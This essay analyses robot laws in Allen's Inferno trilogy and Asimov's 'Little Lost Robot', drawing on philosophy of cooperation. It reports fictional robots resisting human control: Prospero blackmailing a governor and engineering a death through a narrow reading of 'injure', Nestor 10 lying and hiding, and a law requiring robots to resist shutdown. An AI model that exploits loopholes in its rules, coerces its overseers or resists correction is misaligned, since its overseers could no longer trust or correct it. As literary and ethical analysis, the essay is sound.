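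However, the Settlers still use labour-saving machines. In *Inferno* their governments subsidise the smuggling of automated goods onto the planet, hoping to undermine its robot economy. If Infernals replaced their robots with these goods, they might end up nearly as dependent as before, although no thinking being would have to do the work.

A ban on robots would also be hard, at least at first, on people who rely on them even to get dressed. It would not settle what to do with existing robots. The gangs want to destroy them, which Leving could not accept if she meant what she said about thinking beings.

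## What does it mean for a robot to cooperate, and how does it work out in the story?

Someone who gives a robot an order has already decided what the robot will do. A Three-Law robot ordered to dig a trench along a marked line digs it. Cooperation starts from a goal that two parties share, such as getting water to a row of young trees, and they decide together how to reach it. The robot might point out that a pipe would lose less water than a trench, which a good partner would want to know.

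Leving's New Second Law requires robots to cooperate but doesn't define cooperation. The best-known philosophical account is in Michael Bratman's 1992 paper "Shared Cooperative Activity". Comparing the law with that account shows how much Leving left open.

### What partners need

Bratman's paper begins with three features of cooperation, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises. Partners respond to each other's intentions and actions, they commit themselves to the joint activity, and they commit themselves to supporting each other in it. The harder question is what each partner has to intend. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, answers it with the example of two people travelling to Boston:

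- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention to go.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they adjust to one another along the way.
- Each will normally keep the intention for as long as the other does, and no longer.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Because cooperating means relying on the other person's intention, kidnapping doesn't count as cooperation. In *Joint Action*, Butterfill describes Bratman's example of going to New York "in the Mafia sense". One traveller plans to point a gun at the other and force him into the boot of a car. Both may intend to go to New York together, but the gunman's plan would work even if his passenger didn't intend to go.

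The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* shows why plans need to fit together, using the example of two people who both intend to paint a house. One plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over, so they do not yet share an intention to paint it. Plans that matched by luck would not be enough either, because each person has to be willing to change plans if a conflict comes up.

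Bratman's requirement of mutual support is modest. As Hoffman explains, partners sometimes help only in exchange for getting what they want, so Bratman requires a commitment to help in at least some situations where the other needs it.

Bratman now presents his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether people can do it in other ways, so a robot that failed one of them might still be cooperating. The conditions nevertheless reveal an oddity in the New Second Law, which by itself can at most make a robot ready to cooperate. A New Law robot can intend the joint work, adjust its plans and help when an engineer gets stuck. But if the engineer thinks of the robot as a kind of shovel, they are not partners, however willing the robot is.

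The New Second Law also lacks a condition found in Bratman's model, in which each partner normally continues cooperating only as long as the other does. Leving's law makes an exception only for conflicts with the First Law, so on a literal reading a robot must keep helping people who give it nothing in return.

### With which humans, and for whose ends?

Bratman developed his account for small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else. He calls this "modest sociality", as Butterfill notes. The New Law robots, however, have to cooperate under human managers on a project to repair a planet. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro complains that theories built on duets and house-painting cannot account for "massively shared agency", his term for multitudes working on something like Wikipedia, and terraforming belongs in the same category.

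On a project that size, "cooperate with human beings" could refer to whoever happens to ask, the robot's manager, the government or humanity in general. Inferno's humans seldom want the same thing. The Settlers run the terraforming base, the governor has to keep the Spacers' support, and the Ironheads want no New Law robots at all. An Ironhead could ask a New Law robot to help him print leaflets calling for the destruction of New Law robots. He is a human being, and printing injures nobody. The robot could refuse in order to protect itself, but the danger is remote, and the New Laws give no clear answer. A Three-Law robot that gets conflicting orders can at least fall back on its duties to its owner, but the New Second Law does not mention owners.

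A robot can cooperate with people without sharing their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. Likewise, a robot could plant trees in the hope of earning its freedom while the engineer beside it just wants rain. But somebody has to choose the goal. In Bratman's account, people who share an intention also bargain about how to carry it out. Two people who intend to cook dinner together, for example, still have to decide what to cook. Leving's wording of the law doesn't settle whether a robot may take part in either decision.

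Salomone-Sehr's *Cooperation* disputes that partners need a shared intention. Workers on an assembly line can cooperate with their boss and with each other even if they don't care about the firm's profits and don't know what their part is for. Their work fits together because a supervisor gave the instructions with a single project in mind. On this view, following orders can be a way of cooperating, which makes the new Second Law harder to distinguish from the old one. Salomone-Sehr also mentions that transport staff might thank commuters for their cooperation when they move through a station in an orderly way. An Infernal who understood "cooperate" this way could find little difference between a New Law robot and one bound by the old Second Law.

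But Salomone-Sehr adds a condition that would trouble that owner. People cooperate only if none of them undermines another's agency, for example by coercing or exploiting them. In a case he takes from Bratman, Japanese troops and British prisoners of war both intend to build a bridge over the River Kwai. They may share the intention, but they are not cooperating, because the troops are coercing the prisoners.

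The two philosophers also disagree about the minimum needed for cooperation. Salomone-Sehr counts commuters who avoid colliding in a crowded station as cooperating, because they are sharing the space. Bratman borrows a similar case from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to show what falls short of acting together. Strangers on a crowded pavement can avoid bumping into each other without going for a walk together. If Salomone-Sehr's standard applied on Inferno, a New Law robot might satisfy the Second Law for long periods just by staying out of people's way.

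### Are the laws too vague to bind anyone?

Dunn objected that a robot like Prospero can interpret the New Laws to mean anything, which is understandable given how much they leave open. If that is true, they are hardly laws, because a robot could do whatever it wanted and then find a reading under which it had cooperated.

The best reply is that people live under vague rules all the time. Contracts often require good faith and drivers have to take reasonable care, though nobody has a complete list of what either involves. Such rules still have clear cases. A driver who reads a newspaper at the wheel is not taking reasonable care, and a New Law robot that promised to run a pump and then smashed it would not be cooperating. Asimov's laws are vague too, since a robot has to decide for itself what counts as harm.

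A stricter definition might not have helped Leving much either. Salomone-Sehr doubts that any method guarantees cooperation, because people can use every method of coordinating their work for exploitation. If Leving had listed the acts that count as cooperation, such as sharing information and finishing agreed tasks, a robot could still have done all of them for a gang of thieves.

But a court can overrule drivers on whether they took reasonable care, and over time its decisions make the rule more definite. Nobody on Inferno does this for the New Laws. A human can tell a New Law robot that it is being uncooperative, but the robot decides whether to agree. A human could settle most such arguments with a Three-Law robot by giving an order. So part of Dunn's objection still holds, because each New Law robot judges for itself whether it is cooperating.

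Prospero is a less convincing example than Dunn suggests. The murder plot at the end of *Utopia* depends on a narrow reading of "injure", which appears in both codes, and the vagueness of "cooperate" has little to do with it. Prospero despises humans and Three-Law robots, but according to TV Tropes, the other New Law robots seem too busy with their own security and survival to bother with hatred. The New Laws apparently leave most robots fairly harmless, though Spacers are used to a much stronger guarantee.

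### Perfectionists on Purgatory

*Inferno* begins about a year after *Caliban*. The New Law robots work on the island of Purgatory for the Limbo project, which is trying to repair the planet's climate. According to *Inferno* (2024), a review on David M. Switzer's website, only New Law robots are allowed on the island and only Three-Law robots on the mainland. Built-in range restrictors are supposed to keep the New Law robots from leaving.

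This arrangement has some merit, because the robots are new, the Spacers are afraid of them, and an island is a sensible place to try out a machine that doesn't have to obey. But the restrictors also confine a workforce. The robots may decline a job that doesn't count as cooperation, but they may not leave to look for work, or anything else, somewhere they would like better. By Salomone-Sehr's standard, this looks too much like the building of the bridge over the River Kwai to count as cooperation, and it would fail even if every robot on the island believed in the project, as the prisoners could have believed in their bridge.

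The robots do seem to believe in cooperation, but Governor Grieg says they are not working out well in the job they were built for. One scene shows why, as a group of them spends too long looking for a perfect solution when a workable one would do. TV Tropes describes one robot as aggrieved at the idea of settling for 99.5 per cent efficiency.

The New Laws go wrong here in a surprising way, because robots with a right to free time take the work more seriously than their managers do. They and the humans agree about the goal but disagree about when they have reached it, like the two painters with different colours in mind. A New Law robot has to be persuaded to stop at 99.5 per cent, where a Three-Law robot would stop when told to, and the planet's condition leaves no time for long arguments about half a per cent.

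This perfectionism is hard to blame entirely on the Second Law. Partners who adjusted to each other would take a deadline into account, so a more cooperative robot would presumably be less of a perfectionist. The gravitonic brain may also contribute. Confinement can't have helped, since a robot with nowhere else to go has little reason to finish early.

### Smuggling, blackmail and lies

Smugglers help some of the robots leave Purgatory and get rid of their restrictors, which The Science Fiction Review describes as "supposedly infallible". The trade is called rustbacking, and a New Law robot that reaches the mainland is a rustback, a word that echoes "wetback", the American slur for Mexican migrants. Rustbacking causes a good deal of friction between the Spacers and the Settlers.

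Allen's smugglers care only about profit, apart from one named Norlan Fiyle. TV Tropes describes links between their trade and crimes from money laundering to murder. One gang joins the plot to kill Grieg because it sees a threat to its income.

The smugglers nevertheless come closer to Bratman's idea of partnership than the Limbo project does. A smuggler and a robot both intend the robot to reach the mainland. Each relies on the other's intention, their plans have to fit together, and either would normally call the trip off if the other backed out. The smuggler wants money and the robot wants freedom, but Bratman allows partners to have different reasons. The bargain is still unequal, because the robots have no legal way to leave and a smuggler can charge a desperate customer more or less what he likes. Salomone-Sehr might well call that exploitation, although the smugglers do give the robots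 something they want in return.

Rustbacking also creates a conflict within the Second Law. A robot that works with the smugglers is cooperating with human beings, but it is also defying the governor, who is human too. Nothing in the New Laws ranks either above the other. Prospero sides with the smugglers for much of *Inferno*. He could escape himself, but he stays on Purgatory to organise other robots' escapes.

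Prospero also tries to change the policy directly. Grieg has banned robots from his party as a diplomatic gesture, so Prospero and Caliban visit him afterward. The Science Fiction Review writes that they intend to plead with him. TV Tropes describes the visit as blackmail, with Prospero threatening to expose every scandal connected with the terraforming project at once unless Grieg frees the New Law robots. These descriptions could both be accurate if Prospero turned to threats after the plea failed.

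The threat doesn't work, even though Grieg is struggling to keep enough people happy to avoid impeachment. Every one of the scandals Prospero threatens to reveal involves one of Grieg's political enemies, so the governor doesn't care if they come out.

It is hard to see how the Second Law allowed Prospero to blackmail Grieg. Bargaining is part of cooperation, but blackmail is coercion, and Salomone-Sehr's test applies to robots as much as to humans. Perhaps Prospero thinks he owes cooperation to the project and not to the governor personally. He may also think that cooperating with the smugglers is enough, or that Grieg gave up any claim on him by keeping the New Law robots on an island. He evidently does not count a ruined career as an injury. The New Laws are loose enough to allow any of these excuses, which is roughly what Dunn was worried about.

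The two robots' visit spoils the plan of Grieg's killer, who wanted his own meeting with the governor to be the last of the night so that the murder would look impossible. The visit also makes the robots suspects. They confess to the attempted blackmail, but Donald thinks they may have admitted to a small crime to hide a bigger one.

They are telling the truth, but both can lie, so the confession does not clear them. Kresh could normally trust a Three-Law robot's account of the same evening. Human witnesses can lie just as Prospero can, and police forces manage with them. Donald has sensors that help him judge whether a human suspect is telling the truth, though he often points out that they can be wrong. But Infernals are not used to judging a robot's honesty.

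Lying also matters to cooperation in general. Partners in Bratman's account are mostly open about their intentions, and a manager who can't tell whether a robot is hiding something will struggle to plan with that robot. Leving could have added a duty of honesty to her laws. Without one, the robots can keep secrets, soon including a large one, from people who want to harm them.

### Exile to Valhalla

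Some of the escaped robots have built an underground city, Valhalla, to hide in, in the planet's Utopia region. After the events of *Inferno*, all the remaining New Law robots go into exile there. They keep its exact location secret even from their few human friends, because many humans and Three-Law robots would gladly destroy it.

Whether the robots in Valhalla still obey the Second Law depends on what it requires. If New Law robots must seek out humans to cooperate with, every resident of Valhalla breaks the law every day. If they only have to cooperate when a human proposes something, they can comply by making themselves hard to find. They might also satisfy the law in the same weak sense as Salomone-Sehr's commuters, by living where they don't get in anyone's way. Nothing seems to go wrong in their brains when they live apart from humans, so the law probably doesn't require them to seek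 humans out.

Leving still meets Caliban and Prospero from time to time. The robots learn about the comet plan early from Fiyle, the one smuggler who cared about them, who now sells information for a living and also tells the Settlers and the Ironheads. The comet should stabilise the climate for everybody, but the robots are the ones who have to move.

Prospero changes for the worse in exile. He appoints himself leader of the city. TV Tropes describes him as more or less a dictator who probably bullies others to stay in power and can no longer tell his people's interests from his own. During the evacuation he insists on sending a tenth of the population to a site a few kilometres from the predicted edge of the first crater, because he wants a seaport there. When Caliban objects, Prospero answers that the needs of the many justify the risk.

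Caliban can't appeal to Leving's laws, because they don't protect robots from one another. This may not have seemed important when Leving expected her robots to work among humans. But in a city of robots, the Second Law almost never applies, and Prospero can be as domineering as he likes.

### Did cooperation fail, or did humans never offer it?

The New Law robots work imperfectly, run away, blackmail the governor and finally hide. An Ironhead could take this as proof that robots need to obey, but the humans did very little that Bratman would recognise as cooperation. They chose the project, confined the robots to an island and offered them no way to earn their release. Many Spacers regarded the robots as an unnatural perversion. In his review for *Vector*, Bisson wrote that the New Laws' cooperation might answer the question of what people owe the slaves they create, but that it remains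 "chains of a different sort".

The law binds only robots, and Leving had no way to build a matching law into humans. But Inferno's government could have passed ordinary laws that required humans to cooperate too. It could have given the robots a share in planning the work, or set a date for removing the restrictors. This might have hurt Grieg politically. It would also have put the smugglers out of business, since the robots could have travelled legally.

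How we judge the rustbacks depends on whether the work on Purgatory was ever a partnership. Gilbert holds that people who act together are jointly committed, so each can demand that the others do their part, and nobody may leave without the others' agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find this last requirement too strong. Under Gilbert's rule, a robot that had entered a real partnership would wrong its partners by slipping away at night. But she also holds that such a commitment begins only when everyone has openly expressed readiness for it, and the restrictors were in place whether or not the robots were ready.

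Bratman is more doubtful that acting together always creates obligations, and one of his hard cases is a partner coerced into taking part. On either view, the robots had not promised to stay. They may have owed the planet some help, as anyone able to prevent a disaster might, but the humans could not reasonably accuse them of breaking an agreement.

Better treatment would not have solved everything. It might not have cured the perfectionism or changed Prospero, who ends up killing New Law robots who had done him no harm. Some of the trouble also comes from a difference in power that no statute would remove. In a passage quoted in Switzer's review of *Utopia*, Caliban tells Prospero that "we survive at their sufferance", because humans can destroy the robots, who can't do the same to them. That makes it hard for the robots to bargain freely, even with humans who mean well.

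Still, the trilogy contains one good example of the honesty that the humans could have tried earlier. They had used Dee as a tool in an elaborate pretence. When she recovers from discovering that her simulation is real, she asks to speak to Kresh. She wants to know whether he believes Caliban's message that Beddle is safe. Kresh says he does, and with an honest answer she becomes more useful to the humans, agreeing to guide the comet. Dee is a Three-Law robot, so the New Laws don't explain her cooperation.

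### The same choice in real AI

Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell studied a version of Leving's choice mathematically in "Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017). They modelled a person who gives orders but sometimes makes mistakes, and compared a robot that follows every order literally with one that treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. They proved that the second robot can serve the person better when she is not perfectly rational.

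The result depends on the robot having a good model of the person. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot may confidently overrule a sensible order. For example, a robot that did not know its engineers cared about time might keep working towards 100 per cent efficiency after they told it to stop. The paper suggested that robots should use some judgement but lean towards obedience, and look for signs that their model is wrong.

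Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats refusing a task and resisting correction as separate matters. Claude may decline work it considers wrong and argue against a decision, like a conscientious objector. It should not use deception, sabotage or escape to stop the people legitimately responsible for it from shutting it down or retraining it. Anthropic also lists things it will try to do in return, such as explaining its reasons and asking for Claude's views on decisions that affect it.

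The same New Laws that let a robot refuse to fetch tea also require it to protect itself. If its makers try to switch it off for good, under the Third Law it must resist them in any way that does not injure anyone.

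## What changes when a robot no longer has to rescue people?

Asimov wrote about robots with no duty to rescue people in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), forty-six years before *Caliban*. The story takes place at Hyper Base, an asteroid where physicists are developing an interstellar drive. Their work sometimes exposes them to weak gamma radiation, which a person can safely stand for half an hour. Gamma rays ruin positronic brains, but the inaction clause made the nearest robot rush in to drag the physicist out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded and the work stopped, but if it was slightly stronger, the robot collapsed on the way and the base lost an expensive machine.

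The staff tried reasoning with the robots, which replied that a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out didn't work either, because the First Law takes priority over obeying orders. The government therefore asked the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, for twelve Nestor robots with a shorter First Law: "No robot may harm a human being." These robots still had to obey orders and protect themselves.

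The physicists' request was reasonable. Like Leving, they complained that nobody can take a sensible risk with a Three-Law robot nearby, and they had already tried everything short of changing the law.

### Calvin's falling weight

Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, hears about the altered Nestors only when one of them goes missing. She is horrified. Her colleague Peter Bogert challenges her to name one way in which such a robot could hurt somebody, and she describes this one:

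1. A robot holds a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it is fast and strong enough to catch the weight again before it lands.
2. The robot lets go. Since it can still catch the weight, letting go harms nobody, and the law permits it.
3. Gravity now does the work, and the robot only has to decide whether to step in.
4. The robot changes its mind and lets the weight fall. It has allowed a death, which the shorter law does not forbid.

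Bogert calls this an awful stretch of the imagination. The scenario works only if the robot really intends to catch the weight when it lets go. A robot that had planned the death from the start would know that letting go would kill someone, and the ban on harming should stop it. Under the full First Law, the robot would have to catch the weight whatever it had decided.

Nobody in the story dies this way. The trouble with the missing robot, Nestor 10, begins when a physicist who has fallen behind with his work swears at him and tells him to go lose himself. Nestor 10 obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary Nestors from a visiting ship. When Calvin questions all 63, every one denies having worked at the base. Bogert thinks Nestor 10 is lying out of obedience. The physicist had more authority over him than anyone else and gave the order as forcefully as he could, so nobody can cancel it. Calvin thinks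 resentment also plays a part. She believes robots resent taking orders from people they consider inferior, and that only a complete First Law keeps this resentment harmless.

She tries to find Nestor 10 by dropping a weight toward a seated man and knocking it aside with a force beam before it hits him. All 63 robots jump forward to save him, including Nestor 10, who is imitating the others. She then warns the robots that they will have to cross deadly electric cables to reach the man. The ordinary robots should go anyway, and only Nestor 10 should stay put to protect himself. But none of them moves, because Nestor 10 has persuaded the others that a robot destroyed on the way saves nobody and cannot save anyone later.

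The First Law's inaction clause is less dependable than it looks. Sixty-two robots with the complete First Law sat and watched a man in apparent danger because another robot had given them a plausible argument for not intervening.

Calvin catches Nestor 10 by sitting under the weight herself. She tells the robots that lethal gamma rays lie between them and her, but the rays are harmless infrared. Only Nestor 10, who has learned some physics at the base, can tell the difference, and he gets up because he expects the others to do the same. When she orders him to come to her, he knocks her down, still insisting that nobody must find him. A burst of gamma rays destroys him. Calvin thinks that he was trying to attack her and that the remains of his First Law were holding him back. The episode suggests that a robot with half a First Law may not keep even that half reliably. It isn't an example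 of her loophole, because Nestor 10 did more than fail to help.

### How Prospero plans a death

The New First Law has the same gap as the Nestors' version. In *Utopia*, Prospero finds a use for this gap that Calvin did not think of, and that use depends on the comet.

Inferno's southern hemisphere is nearly all water and its northern hemisphere is largely desert. The astrophysicist Davlo Lentrall wants to break up a comet and drop the pieces in a line running north to the pole. According to The Science Fiction Review's *Isaac Asimov’s Utopia by Roger MacBride Allen*, the craters would form a huge channel from the southern ocean to the northern ice cap, which nobody could dig by conventional means. The final plan uses twelve fragments. Once humans have aimed them, anyone still in the impact zone will die without any action by a robot.

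Allen (1996), in *Utopía*, the Spanish edition of the novel, describes the plot in detail:

1. The informer Norlan Fiyle tells Prospero that Ironhead leader Simcor Beddle plans to blow up Valhalla, the New Law robots' city. Prospero moves most of its residents out early.
2. Prospero hides aboard Beddle's aircar, shoots the five robots travelling with him and puts Beddle to sleep, presumably with a safe anaesthetic.
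3. He shuts Beddle in an airtight cargo box, with bottled air and a device to remove carbon dioxide, and pulls it along the bed of a lake to the city's underwater entrance.
4. He puts Beddle in an office with food, water, a bed and a toilet. Across the room he sets up a barrier of light beams, wired to the bomb that Beddle had meant to use on the city.
5. He waits with his prisoner. Outside he has a small craft that can reach orbit, so he can leave at the last moment.

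Prospero takes care never to hurt Beddle physically. If Beddle walks through the beams, he sets off the bomb himself. If he stays, the comet kills him, and Prospero can say that Lentrall, Governor Kresh and the engineers did it. The original First Law would force Prospero to let Beddle out, but the New First Law doesn't require robots to rescue people.

Calvin's robot has to change its mind while the weight is falling, whereas Prospero intends Beddle to die all along. His excuse is that somebody else's action, not his own, will directly cause the death. Most people would reject this, just as they would reject it from a man who locked someone in a burning house and then blamed the fire. Prospero's plan therefore depends on a very narrow reading of "injure" as well as the removal of the inaction clause.

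The strain of holding to that reading has damaged Prospero. When Caliban finds him, his fingers are twitching and he stumbles over the word "kill". He explains that he can only plan, conspire and take advantage of opportunities, then urges Caliban to shoot Beddle for him. The New First Law still prevents Prospero from shooting Beddle himself, but it hasn't prevented him from arranging the death.

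### What the ransom note gives away

The kidnapper leaves a note at the aircar demanding that the government stop the comet and pay 500,000 in trading credits into a numbered bank account. Justen Devray, the planet's police commander, freezes almost every outgoing bank transfer on Inferno for just under three minutes, pays the money and traces it to an account belonging to Jadelo Gildern, Beddle's security chief. Devray concludes that someone has framed Gildern, because Gildern would have hidden his tracks better, but arrests him anyway to make the real kidnapper feel safe.

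Caliban has also surrendered to the police, hoping that mobs will be less likely to blame the New Law robots while he is in custody. In the cells he hears Gildern and Fiyle puzzling over the note. Fiyle thinks kidnappers want either money or a political concession, and that asking for both makes no sense. He also mentions that somebody shot the aircar's robots in the back of the head, as if executing them.

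Caliban knows how much Prospero despises Three-Law robots. He then sees that Prospero would gain from any response to the note. If the government pays, the money discredits Gildern and the Ironheads. If the government diverts the comet, Valhalla survives. If it does neither, the New Law robots' worst enemy dies.

Finally, Caliban asks Fiyle for the exact words of the note, which ends, according to TV Tropes, with "or Beddle will die". A New Law robot could not threaten to kill Beddle, but it could write this, because it would only be predicting a death that it planned to allow.

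Human kidnappers might write the same thing, so the phrase would prove little by itself. It convinces Caliban because he already has a suspect with a motive and a grudge. The note's offer is also false, because Beddle could identify Prospero, so Prospero could not release him even if the government met both demands.

### Which missing law made this possible?

Prospero and the Nestors both lack the duty to rescue people, and the Nestors are good evidence that this, rather than the end of obedience, makes the plot possible. Prospero makes more use of not having to obey than any other New Law robot does, but the Nestors had to follow orders like any other robot and could still have used the falling weight Calvin described. Nestor 10 became dangerous partly because he obeyed so thoroughly.

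Obedience might still have saved Beddle. When Caliban arrives, Beddle is pleading with Prospero and offering to sign any promise Prospero wants. Once Beddle realises a second robot is in the room, he orders it to disarm the bomb and get him out. Caliban has no laws and need not obey. But if Beddle had given Prospero the same order, and Prospero had been under Asimov's Second Law, the order would have carried great weight, because switching off some light beams injures nobody.

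Under the New Laws, Beddle can only ask Prospero to cooperate, and they share no goal. Prospero can also tell himself that he is cooperating with the people who are bringing down the comet.

Obedience would still have been a weaker safeguard than the inaction clause, because no order can override the duty to rescue. Nobody could cancel the order for Nestor 10 to lose himself, and Beddle's order might also have failed if a human kidnapper had told an obedient robot, forcefully enough, to ignore whatever the prisoner said.

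So dropping the inaction clause created the loophole, and dropping the duty to obey removed a rule that might have closed it. Prospero's motive came from Beddle's plan to destroy Prospero's city, not from either change to the laws.

### What does the duty to rescue cost?

A Three-Law robot would never have left Beddle to die, but in the trilogy the duty to rescue people also ruins several robots and nearly ruins the planet.

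Early in *Caliban*, a maintenance robot breaks down beside the injured Leving instead of helping her. A robot without a duty to rescue people might have kept functioning and called a doctor, though its laws would not have required it to. In *Inferno*, Kresh's police robot, Donald, almost locks up in the same way when he finds Governor Grieg's body, partly because, according to TV Tropes, he had approved the arrangements for protecting Grieg.

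Kaelor, Lentrall's assistant, is a more complicated case. Most robots on Inferno would refuse even to help formulate the comet problem, because a successful simulation might lead to a real comet that put people in danger. Lentrall had ordered Kaelor before he found the comet, for Operation Snowball, which also involved considering many risky possibilities. After long arguments, a reluctant designer had given Kaelor an unusually weak First Law for hypothetical situations. Kaelor could therefore run the simulations, although he gloomily wondered whether Lentrall would manage the real operation without killing anyone.

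The weakened law failed when a hypothetical danger became real. When Lentrall and Leving tried to get the comet's lost position out of Kaelor's memory, he burned out his own brain to stop them. Leving later explained that such a robot suffers an enormous shock when an imagined risk becomes real. Kaelor's death achieved nothing, because a few hours later Gildern gave the government a copy of the data that he had stolen earlier.

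Handing over the information would not have meant injuring anyone himself, because any deaths would have resulted from what others did with it. A ban on injuring people, read as narrowly as Prospero reads it, would therefore have let Kaelor hand it over. His duty to prevent harm forbade this, and it outranked both his orders and his own survival. He may also have misjudged the harm. The comet might kill people, but without it the planet's climate might kill many more, though more slowly.

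The humans told Dee, the robotic mind that helps control the terraforming, that Inferno is a simulation, instead of using a weaker law as Lentrall had. The lie works well for years, and without it Kresh could hardly have got a straight answer about the comet from a Three-Law mind. But anyone who tells Dee the truth can stop the project. She has also begun to suspect it on her own, because events on Inferno seem too irrational for anyone to have designed them.

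### Donald tells the truth

The police on Inferno normally keep kidnappings secret from robots, and Leving explains why when Beddle disappears. Robots have been coping with the comet by helping with the evacuation, because the danger is general and each robot knows the others are doing their share. They would find it much harder to leave the rescue of a particular man to others when he may be in the path of the first fragment. Since nobody can prove he is somewhere else, no robot can dismiss the possibility.

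Leving and Kresh decide to switch off every robot that knows. Leving has already sent Donald to wait in another room with orders to do nothing, but he works out what they are planning and runs away. The First Law overrides her order because a robot that is switched off cannot rescue anybody.

Donald hides in a cleft in a rock for nearly four days without revealing the secret, using as little power as possible so that heat detectors won't find him. He realizes that a mass search would pull robots away from the evacuation and might lead to other deaths. Keeping quiet also lets him obey part of his orders. But the pressure grows as the comet gets closer. With eighteen hours left and no news of Beddle, he broadcasts everything he knows to every robot in range. Then he calls Dee and tells her that Inferno is real.

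He knows this will cause chaos and may doom the planet, but he cannot stop himself. When he comes back to apologise, Kresh is furious but thinks blaming him would be as pointless as blaming the sun for shining.

Within a couple of hours, robots have begun about 550 separate searches. They have taken over about 112 transport vehicles, leaving alone any that carry people, and thrown out valuable cargo to make them faster. Other robots have frozen. The searchers have almost no chance of finding Beddle, because they don't know where Valhalla is, and the comet will destroy any that stay too long.

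In the novel, Dee keeps running at this point, although plot summaries usually describe her as shutting down. She cuts off communication with Dum, the Settler computer that works alongside her, and stops answering the humans. The engineers can't steer the comet by hand or get her out of the system. If she does nothing, the comet will hit the planet out of control and do far more damage than the plan allows for.

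Dee finally asks to speak to Kresh alone. By then the impact is about four hours away and it is too late to divert the comet. She can break it up and guide the pieces down, which will kill anyone in the impact zone, or use an emergency programme that would end any hope of repairing the climate. She asks him what to do, and he admits he has no idea.

Caliban breaks the deadlock with a radio message. He says he has worked out where Beddle must be and has about an even chance of saving him. He tells the other robots that their own chances are one in several million and that they should turn back, and many do. Kresh tells Dee that Caliban can be trusted, and she goes ahead with the comet. Beddle may still die, but someone much better placed than Dee is trying to rescue him, and that seems to ease her duty in the way Leving described.

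Donald would have had no reason to run away or tell Dee anything if his First Law had lacked the inaction clause. But the New First Law might still have forbidden Dee to guide the comet onto a place where a man may be, since that looks like injuring him. It would also have allowed her to do nothing while the comet fell uncontrolled on an inhabited planet, so a New Law Dee could have been worse for the people of Inferno than the one they had.

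### Could a narrower duty work?

Asimov's earlier Zeroth Law might have kept Donald quiet. Under this law, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces to *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. It outranks the First Law, so a robot could put a planet's future ahead of one man's life.

But a robot can rarely be sure what will benefit humanity. In the same novel, a robot called Giskard acts on the Zeroth Law, and his doubts about the result destroy his brain. A robot without such doubts might be more frightening. Prospero already justifies killing other New Law robots as the greatest good for the greatest number.

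Leving could have chosen a more modest solution, requiring her robots to rescue anyone they had put in danger themselves. This would resemble the law in England and most of the United States, where people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger but can be responsible for failing to deal with a danger they created.

A Nestor with this duty would have had to catch the weight it dropped, but it need not have interfered with the physicists working in gamma fields. Prospero would have had to release Beddle, while Donald, who had no part in the kidnapping, could have stayed silent. Leving would have kept most of what she wanted from the change, since her robots could still have let a stranger drown. Dee would still have had to decide whether to bring down a comet that would hit someone.

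### The law behind each failure

| Failure | Main law behind it | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Nestor 10 hides, lies and finally attacks Calvin. | Second Law: he has to obey an order to lose himself. | His First Law is incomplete, and Calvin thinks he resents humans. |
| A robot drops a weight and chooses not to catch it (Calvin's hypothetical case). | First Law without the inaction clause | The robot changes its mind after letting go. |
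| Prospero leaves Beddle between a bomb and a comet. | New First Law, which has no inaction clause | Prospero reads "injure" very narrowly and does not have to obey Beddle. |
| The maintenance robot breaks down beside Leving. | Original First Law, which the robot cannot satisfy | Its brain cannot cope with the failure. |
| Kaelor destroys himself to withhold the comet data. | Inaction clause | His designer weakened the First Law only for hypothetical dangers. |
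| Donald reveals the kidnapping and tells Dee that Inferno is real. | Inaction clause, which outranks his orders | Nobody can prove that Beddle is outside the impact zone. |
| Dee stops answering as the comet approaches. | Both halves of the original First Law | Her operators have lied to her since they switched her on. |

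## What does a robot with no laws at all do?

Fredda Leving built Caliban to find out what laws a robot would work out for itself if it were given none. She left the laws out of his gravitonic brain, limited what he could know, and meant him to spend his short life inside the laboratory. According to TV Tropes, he runs on a rechargeable cell that lasts a few days, instead of the atomic power supply that other robots have.

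### What Caliban knew

Caliban wakes without memories but with a datastore, a built-in reference library that supplies answers when he thinks of a question. In *Calibán*, the Spanish edition of the first novel (Allen, 1993), he tries it out and finds ordinary facts, such as what blood is and how it clots, as well as the legal code and the rights of human beings. It also has a map of Hades that he can fly through in his mind, with most of the buildings labeled.

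The gaps are odder. The laboratory where he woke appears on the map as a plain grey block with no label. The Settlers' enclave is a blank space without ground, water or roads, and the datastore has no entry for the word "Settler", which he reads on a sign there. The map stops at the city limits, so he imagines walking to the edge of the world and looking out at nothing. The datastore also has nothing on how robots fit in among humans. Caliban soon concludes that somebody deliberately removed information.

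Leving probably left out the Three Laws because a robot that had read about them might have adopted them, and she would have learned nothing about what it would choose. She probably left out the Settlers because rejecting robots is a large part of what makes them Settlers, so they would be hard to explain without mentioning robots. The map is more puzzling, because Caliban was never going to leave the building. Perhaps she wanted him to have a society to think about.

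Although Leving gave Caliban no laws, TV Tropes notes that a single overriding objective drives him without his knowledge. This is presumably the search for laws of his own, which would mean that Leving built in a need for them.

### Two days in Hades

When Caliban wakes, Leving is lying at his feet, and his left arm is stretched out with the fist clenched, as if he had just hit her. He kneels, dips a finger in her blood and checks that it is as sticky as it should be. He senses that he ought to react strongly, with "some response that was not there at all", as Allen puts it. Then he leaves because he doesn't like standing in blood, and he tracks it out of the building.

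Whatever ethics Caliban has later, he starts with none. The Science Fiction Review points out that an ordinary robot would have sent for help immediately. Caliban means Leving no harm, but he walks away while she is bleeding because he finds the floor unpleasant, which would be hard to defend if a man did it.

That night Caliban thinks of going back to look for clues about himself. The datastore then turns up a law against leaving the scene of a crime before the police have asked their questions. The legal code seems to be about humans, but he guesses that a robot could get into trouble too. He stays away to avoid punishment, and this is his first decision about the law.

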